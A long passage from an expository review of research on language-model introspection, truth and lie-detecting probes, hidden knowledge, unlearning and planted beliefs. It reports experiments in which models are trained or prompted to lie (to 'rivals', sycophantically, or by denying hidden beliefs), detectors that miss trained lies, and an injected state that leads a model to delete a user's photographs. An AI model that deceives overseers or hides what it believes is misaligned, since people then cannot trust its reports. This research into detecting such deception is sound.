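The researchers traced the model's answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Gate" heads affected whether the model reported a change, and "router" heads affected which position it named. When they combined gate activity from one injection with router activity from another, the model usually named the position indicated by the router heads. When they returned the gate heads to normal, the model mostly stopped naming a position, even though the router heads still carried the location.

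Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly is introspection if the anomaly is internal, causes the report and doesn't simply become the answer. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. The study does show that in some models an internal change can cause a correct statement about it, which the statement alone could not show. How much else models can report this way is a separate question.

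*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that locating an injected disturbance is an easy case. The researchers injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences and tested OLMo 3 32B at different stages of its training. Early on, a simple probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The probe did better than chance even when the weights were still random, so a strong injection leaves an obvious trace in an untrained network. A model doesn't need much ability to inspect its own thinking to report such a trace.

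### Asking for a number

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states, for instance how happy they are from 0 to 9. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probe readings for four states, including interest and wellbeing, in eight models. They took the probe readings while the model was writing an ordinary reply and again just before it gave its rating.

The rating question typically moved the probe readings by 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings at the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as much. Where ratings and probe readings were positively related, readings taken before the question explained 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and readings taken after it explained nearly 14 per cent. So the ratings mostly reflected a state that the question had helped to create.

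The ratings weren't very specific either. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But the link between ratings and earlier states was no better in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

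Martorell and Bianchi didn't test ratings of confidence. Asking the kidney model how sure it is that it knows a drug may well disturb its activations too. That matters less for confidence than for happiness, where there are no right answers to check against. We can compare the model's confidence with how often it is right, and don't need it to describe the state it was in a moment earlier.

### A state that affects choices but not reports

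In November 2026, Ferrara reported in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* an experiment on a pattern of activations that other researchers had associated with pain. He injected the pattern into open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing. He also removed the injection and showed each model the text it had written under it, to find out how much the model could tell from the text alone.

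The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, didn't choose "pain" in any of 2,880 trials with that pattern. Without an adapter that the earlier researchers had trained to stop it denying feelings, it reported no change all 17,640 times, including reports on the other patterns. Keeping the injection going while the models answered made little difference at the strength used in the earlier work. But the pattern strongly affected what the model did. When it could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent when Ferrara injected a pattern for sadness.

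A probe could also distinguish pain from sadness at the point where the model began its report, with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. This result is less surprising and easier to dismiss than the effect on choices, because injections leave traces even in untrained networks. After Ferrara trained two smaller models to report the state, they did so perfectly on new tasks, so the information was also in a form the models could learn to use.

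"Pain" may be the wrong name for the pattern. In another test, the pattern made models write words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never words for physical pain, so a model that didn't call it pain might have been right. But that doesn't explain why the model reported no change. A model that reports no unusual state may still be in one that affects its decisions.

### What a report of knowledge is worth

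For ordinary facts, a model's claim to know the answer is useful evidence, particularly on kinds of question where someone has checked its claims before. Most of that evidence reflects general knowledge of which questions are hard for models, so another model could often provide it. The slight evidence that a model has private knowledge of itself concerns its recall of particular facts. For mathematics, having the model attempt the problem and checking the result is better than asking whether it can solve it. A model's claims about its tendencies or reasons deserve less trust until someone has compared them with what it does, and its ratings of its moods deserve very little.

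Newer models may be better at introspection. The most capable models did best in Lindsey's experiments, and Ackerman found a similar trend. But the frontier models in *Strangers to Themselves* had mainly become better at predicting AI systems in general, so greater capability doesn't guarantee better introspection.

A model's claim to know something is also easier to check than its claim not to know. If the kidney model says it knows which drug to use, we can ask for the name. If it says it doesn't know and then fails to name the drug, it may be ignorant, unable to recognise what it knows, or unwilling to tell us. The failure matches the self-report but doesn't confirm it, because both could come from the same reluctance to answer.

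## What do probes of a model's activations show?

A probe uses a model's activations rather than its reply, so it can give a result even when the model refuses to answer or answers falsely. But researchers have to train the probe on examples where they already know what it should find, and those examples determine what it measures.

### Building a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe on activations from statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record these activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can carry information about the whole statement.

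For each statement, this gives a list of numbers, h, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Many probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the probability that the statement is true, μ is the average of the activations over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose there were only two activations, which came to 0.9 and 0.4 after subtracting the averages, and the weights were 2 and −1. The weighted sum would be 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, and p would be about 0.80.

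Training adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction because moving along it raises the probe's probability that a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, find a direction more simply, by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

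Researchers usually test a probe on a topic missing from its training data. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built early truth probes using small neural networks instead of the linear formula. They had about 6,000 statements on six topics, such as animals and inventions, and trained each probe on five topics before testing it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and a seventh topic. Their probes sorted 69 to 83 per cent of statements on new topics correctly, and did better still on two overlapping topics about cities and capitals.

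*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small model to demonstrate one possible reason why a model that learned to predict text would represent truth. If true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, registering whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. The small model first memorised individual facts and only later developed a direction in its activations that separated true from false.

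### Truth, or something that goes with it

Azaria and Mitchell's statements rarely contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised their accuracy to only 53 to 60 per cent.

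The probes had apparently learned a feature that usually correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such feature could be how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a probe that relied on association would correctly label "Beijing is in China" as true, but would also label "Beijing is not in China" as true.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no truth labels. It looks for a direction along which statements are far from their opposites, since if one is true, the other must be false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed on simple changes of wording. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), explains that it fails because many properties besides truth switch when a statement is negated. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement,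 they don't believe its opposite, so a direction for popular belief would satisfy the method just as well.

Marks and Tegmark replied with cleaner data, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion version, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes generally transferred better in the larger models and when the training data included opposites. In both versions, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations.

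Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Across their negated Spanish statements, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on data like this, so the models must represent something about truth beyond likelihood. However, Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

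Poulis and colleagues found that whether probes fail on negated statements depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

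Their explanation is that the early layers mostly represent a combination of truth and whether the sentence contains a "not", and that the model separates the two in later layers. This may not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they took their activations from the last nine of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers. But Levinstein and Herrmann also used an older model, different probes and different training data.

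### How far one probe reaches

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But nearly all the probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

One was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and gave a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The other used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since a user would then expect falsehoods, the researchers counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

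A probe trained on this second set and tested on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.28, well below chance. The probe may have partly learned to detect plain truth, because the training labels had marked true statements as dishonest. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing, since the training labels may be reversed relative to the test labels.

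A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, some that work in nearly every domain and others that work in only one, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two. So a probe's failure to transfer to another domain doesn't prove that there is no general direction. But this helps little in detecting a new kind of lie, because finding the general direction required examples of every kind.

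Training a model as a chatbot also seems to change how it represents sycophantic lies. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected the 70-billion-parameter Llama's sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before chatbot training and 0.62 after it.

Probes are also less reliable on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes could detect whether these statements were true, but only in later layers, and the same was true of arithmetic. The researchers conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall the fact, and become much weaker when it has to keep track of intermediate results. Diagnosing a patient from age, weight and blood pressure is more like the second task, so success with capital cities is a poor guide to how well a probe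 would work on the kidney model.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) studied whether probes can detect when a model's own answers are correct. If correct answers tend to be short, a probe can succeed by measuring length. To prevent this, they made two versions of each answer, one followed by the word "True" and one by "False", and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was accurate. Neither the answer's length nor the added word was enough on its own to determine this.

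The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others, in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which was about obscure subjects. These probes beat ordinary ones, trained directly on right and wrong answers, in five of six comparisons. But the ordinary probes used activations from a different token, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

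The new labels also don't remove shortcuts as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. If short answers are usually right, then a short answer followed by "True" is usually a match, and so is a long answer followed by "False". A probe that combined length with the added word could still beat chance without access to the model's knowledge. Most of their best results came from non-linear probes, which can combine features in this way. But the probes worked on new sets of questions, which makes it less likely that they relied on quirks of the first set.

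Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to improve transfer by limiting which directions in the activations a probe can use. They had a model play honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and found the three directions along which its activations varied most between characters. Probes limited to these directions generally transferred better to new tests of deception than probes that used the full activations. The same method gave similar results for sycophancy. The study used only two models, both small.

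### When the labels leave two possibilities

Suppose we train a probe on the kidney model's activations in cases where it answers honestly. In these cases, the diagnosis the model thinks is right is always the one it gives. The probe might learn to detect either, and we can't find out which by testing it on more honest cases. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game.

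The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. It replies with one of two letters, and the code that connects letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a particular letter.

| | Ally, bit 0 | Ally, bit 1 | Rival, bit 0 | Rival, bit 1 |
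|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows are identical for allies, so training a probe on ally trials to detect the true value gives the same probe as training it to detect the prescribed answer.

Now we test this probe on rival trials. Let s₁ be its score on a random trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random trial where the bit is 0. As a detector of the true value, its AUROC is

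A = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

With rivals, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe therefore has an AUROC of

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀) = 1 − A.

The two figures always add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.1 as a truth probe scores 0.9 as a prescribed-answer probe. The first score might make us think that the model has hidden the truth, while the second suggests that the probe works well. Nothing in the training data favours either name.

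Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three separately trained models. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded from them even though the first probe failed.

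The second result has two limitations. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

To address the second problem, Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16, but reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could detect it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model was computing the answer. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

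Perfect aliasing also doesn't determine what an ally-trained probe will do. Two other models that Jayabahu trained with rewards gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, and in those models the ally-trained probes detected the true bit with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, with instructed Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on one prompt's ally trials, but on the same prompt's rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in which prompt's ally trials Jayabahu had trained them on.

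### Getting labels for lies

To avoid perfect aliasing, the training data must include cases where the model says something it believes is false. In Jayabahu's game, the researcher chose the bit and so could label the lies without having to determine what the model believed. With a real model, researchers must first establish that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is what the probe was meant to detect. Labelling the training data therefore involves the same circularity as inferring knowledge from behaviour.

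In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute wanted to test lie detectors on models that had learned to lie through training. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or just repeat the words, rather than lie. So they trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden belief and then deny it in their answers. One learned to believe that the user was female. It used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but when the user asked, it denied knowing their gender.

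Cooney and colleagues kept only examples where the belief appeared in the written reasoning. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. Models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in an average of 60 per cent of cases when built on one base model and 78 per cent when built on the other. They acknowledge that showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The researchers could therefore test detectors only on lies that another method could already expose.

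The researchers compared models trained to lie with models that lied because a prompt told them to. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. One probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, scored 0.85 on the prompted lies but 0.52 on the trained ones. Another, which measures activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 and 0.65. A separate AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen examples where the reasoning revealed the belief.

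Part of this collapse comes from where the researchers set the threshold for calling something a lie. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but the threshold was in the wrong place for the new models. It would therefore be more useful for comparing many replies from the same model than for deciding whether a single reply is a lie.

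### When would an inner state count as a belief?

We should also check a state against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards before calling it a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first, accuracy, requires the state to be mostly right about things we would expect the model to know. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Large models meet this requirement fairly well for simple facts. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief, because researchers can only test it on settled questions, where true claims are usually also easy to verify and widely accepted. They can't separate these properties using a claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there is no agreement on whether to label it true or false.

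Coherence requires the state to treat a statement consistently with its paraphrases, its negation and its combinations with other statements. The evidence for coherence has improved since 2023, because probes from suitable layers of newer models correctly classify sentences containing "not" and simple uses of "and". But coherence requires more than classifying negated sentences correctly. If the state is a degree of belief, the probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and a probe can put both on the right side of 0.5 even when they do not.

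The standard of uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein value this mainly because it would let us discover beliefs about subjects for which we have no labels. Current models meet the standard only partly. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that works across all their domains, but they used labels from every domain to find it. The role-play study described earlier also depended on uniformity, because it used a probe trained on plain facts to score Darwin's outdated theories.

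The last standard, use, requires the state to guide what the model does, as a belief should. A probe can't show this by itself, because activations may contain information that the model never uses. A probe that does better than the model's own answers could be detecting such unused information. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

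### Changing the state

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether LLaMA-2 labels a statement true or false. They ran the model on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", but replaced some of its activations with those from the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacing the activations around the final word and full stop shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE".

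They then took truth directions from statements about cities and used them to change whether the model judged Spanish translations to be true or false. They added the direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe.

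To measure the effect, let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements, the effect is

(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises it from −0.6 to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means D did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements just as it treats true ones. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

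| How they found the direction | False towards true | True towards false |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (the trained linear formula) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Burns and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Difference between averages, using likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The methods in the first three rows classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the model differed greatly. A direction's accuracy at detecting truth is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the model.

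The last row is a reason for caution because its direction came from text with no factual content but still had a large effect. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in these Spanish statements, so some of the effect in the third row may have come from making the statement seem more likely. A direction that only pushed the model towards the word "TRUE" could also produce these results. Marks and Tegmark made this less plausible by changing activations at the end of the statement, before the model gave its verdict, but they didn't rule it out.

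Jayabahu's experiments show even more clearly that a direction can detect information without being an effective way to change the model's answers. In the model that always lied to rivals, the mixed probe detected the bit perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. The model must still have used the bit, because it couldn't have lied every time without it. In a model that had only been told to lie, the ally-trained direction was worse than the mixed one at detecting truth but had a much larger effect on the answers. It may have corresponded more closely to the answer the model was about to give.

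Ying and colleagues found a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing activations along directions specific to one domain usually made the model slightly favour correct answers to factual questions, while changing them along the general direction made it slightly worse at this. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of the specific ones that a probe can use but the model does not rely on. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared methods in the same model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and the difference between averages was better at producing it, but the reverse was true for sycophancy.

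Most of these interventions measure only whether the model gives a true answer or calls a statement true, but a belief should affect more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should suggest something other than an umbrella, such as a newspaper. In the kidney case, pushing the state for "this patient has kidney disease" towards false should make the model less willing to recommend a test or bet that the patient has the disease, without changing what it reports about the patient's age.

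But predicting these effects requires some idea of what the model is trying to do. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help a model deceive people as much as inform them, and its behaviour would differ between the two cases. If we removed the kidney model's belief that a patient was ill and it still answered "No", it might not have been using the belief, or it might have been using it to decide what to hide. To find out which, we would have to change both the belief and any reasons the model has for hiding the diagnosis.

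## How can knowledge that a model does not express be shown to exist?

Suppose the kidney model never names the right drug for a rare disease, however often we ask. It may never have learned the name, or it may contain it in a form that doesn't reach its answers. The second possibility is hidden knowledge, which is information that we can measure inside a model but that the model doesn't express in its outputs. To show that a model has hidden knowledge, we need evidence that the information is inside the model and that its outputs don't express it.

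Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that covers both requirements. They take a question, some right answers, some plausible wrong answers, and a method that gives each answer a score. Knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of right-wrong pairs that the method puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. An external score can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

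In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table compares a probe with two external scores: the probability that the model produces the answer, and the probability that it calls the proposed answer correct.

| Answer | Right? | Produces it | Calls it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
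| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The first score ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. The second ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as correct. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But it gives both right answers less than 0.5, so it would classify both as wrong if each answer were judged on its own. K can still be perfect because it measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, not how high the scores are.

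Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, had another AI model mark the answers, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

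In 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. In 7.2 per cent, the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent. The researchers had supplied the right answer in these cases, and the probe used activations that the model computed after reading it. This is closer to recognition than to recall, as when someone can't think of an actor's name but knows it at once on hearing it.

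### Did the model know, or did the probe?

To keep the probe from learning the tested facts during its own training, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. For marriages, they also checked that nobody appeared as the person asked about in one set and as the answer in the other. A simple linear probe can't learn who made a particular bus from questions that never mention it, so whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones must be in the model's activations.

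The probe could still be detecting something other than knowledge of the fact. In the bus example, both right answers contain "Volvo", a word from the question, and none of the wrong answers do. A probe that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also get a K of 1. The training data could have encouraged another shortcut, because its right answers were the model's own most likely responses, while its wrong ones came from a setting that makes unlikely words much more common. The probe may partly have learned to recognise tidy, standard names, and the answers that the researchers added from a database would also be tidy and standard. Comparing the probe with token probabilities doesn't rule out either shortcut.

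A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct may be picking up visible features of the text rather than unexpressed knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that ten visible features of models' written conclusions to logic problems, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Answers that are short names contain fewer such clues, but still contain some.

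One control is to hide the question from the model and see whether the probe still works. Villuri and colleagues did this in a second experiment, where a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Removing the premises lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. But where false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in different roles, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so there the probe did depend on the model relating the conclusion to the premises. The same check for the bus would be to show Gemma "Volvo Buses" without the question and see whether the probe still scores it above "BMW".

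A classifier given only the input is another useful control. Singh and colleagues used one to test a claim that models can report how strongly they believe a fact that their prompt contradicts. Llama 3 70B had correctly classified the strength of its belief into one of three classes 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time.

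A third control is to probe a different model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did. They found that a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, mostly in the middle and later layers. This is consistent with the model retrieving something from its own memory, although their probes didn't rank possible answers.

Even with all these controls, we often wouldn't know whether the fact had appeared in the model's training data. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on models' knowledge for rarely checking what that data contained. If no training text connected the B58 with Volvo Buses, a correct ranking would be a good guess based on the name.

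### Hidden, or just badly expressed?

In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, judged whether 1,200 conclusions were valid. Half of them were, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. A probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Although the model's answers revealed none of this information, its token scores contained most of it. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but its lead tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and the size of the lead had an AUROC of 0.887.

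Subtracting one fixed amount from the lead raised accuracy to 81 per cent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In larger models, the probe's advantage over the token scores shrank, falling from 0.076 to 0.008 at 8 billion parameters. Since token probabilities count as behaviour, most of this knowledge was already visible in the model's behaviour, but the model was applying a badly placed threshold.

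Villuri and colleagues' result doesn't explain the 40 per cent gap. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged, so it has no effect on K, and Gekhman and colleagues had already compared the probe with token probabilities. The tasks also differ, because a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a model has to recall who made a bus. The result is a bigger problem for studies that compare probes only with a model's final choices. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for example, found that probes for the right option beat the models' own choices in every comparison, but a consistent preference for option A could produce some of that difference.

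Probes don't always reveal more than behaviour does. Villuri and colleagues asked the same small model to follow long routes through a grid, which it couldn't do. The probe scored 0.58 and the model's token scores gave 0.54, both close to guessing.

### Facts that come back

Further training can also reveal stored facts. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget certain facts, such as dangerous information, through a process called unlearning. If the model then fails questions about those facts, they may be gone from its weights or just harder to reach. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests which is true by training the model on some of the facts and checking whether it can then answer questions about the others.

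Suppose we make the kidney model forget 100 unrelated facts about drugs, so that it scores 25 per cent on four-option questions, the same as guessing. We then retrain it on 80 of them, and its score on the other 20 rises to 70 per cent. The retraining didn't include those 20 facts, so the model must have kept at least some of them, unless it just got better at guessing. To rule that out, we would give the same retraining to a model that had never learned the facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind and finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless material that doesn't include it. The study attributes this mainly to syntax, which suggests that unlearning had partly blocked a way of phrasing answers.

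In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased logical clauses that a network had learned, then trained it on unrelated clauses, and found that the erased ones could re-emerge. The fraction of the change in the weights that ran along the same line as the erasure was close to 1 in every training condition, so the new training was mostly undoing the erasure.

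Attempts to recover removed facts don't always succeed. In the 2024 study, the researchers also added made-up birthdays to a model by further training, removed them, and then tested whether they could be recovered. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent with two removal methods but high with a third. The researchers suspect that facts added this way are stored more superficially than facts from the original training, but they tested only one set of added facts.

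Recovering a removed fact shows that the model still stored it, but the fact may also remain when recovery fails. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), special prompts, jailbreaks and compression of the weights all failed to bring back what the researchers had removed from the model Yi-6B, but these are weaker tests than retraining. It is also debatable whether a model *knows* a fact if it contains the information but can't use it in an answer until retrained.

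### Planting a belief

Researchers can test a method of finding what a model knows by planting a belief in the model, which gives them good grounds for saying what the method should find, whereas with ordinary facts they first have to infer what the model knows.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold beliefs that researchers plant in them. In their main method, they described a world in which a false claim was true and had an AI model write many documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. They then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared this method with persuasive system prompts and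 with editing the model's weights directly.

The researchers first checked whether the belief affected the model's answers on other subjects. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and by having another AI model argue against the claim for four turns.

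Editing a model's weights mostly failed to produce a coherent belief. Prompting changed the model's answers on related subjects, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Beliefs planted by training on documents usually survived such pressure, unless they were absurd. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For six claims planted in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

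Probes gave less clear results. A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most planted claims as true and the real facts as false, whether the researchers had planted the claims with prompts or documents. It therefore did not distinguish claims that the model would drop under pressure from claims that it would defend. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths. They found one that identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. They add that the activations for a false claim can differ from those for a true one without the model disbelieving the false claim. For example, their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and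 a probe might detect traces of that.

Methods for planting knowledge through a prompt may be improving. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model once to treat any claim inside a special tag as something it knows. On some tests this works almost as well as training on documents separately for each claim, but on others it works less well.

Researchers can also plant a belief without stating it. In the October 2026 study described earlier, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, training a model on about 340 short reactions, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, was enough to instil that belief. The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why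 something happened or what the model would do about it, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an average of 16.7 per cent.

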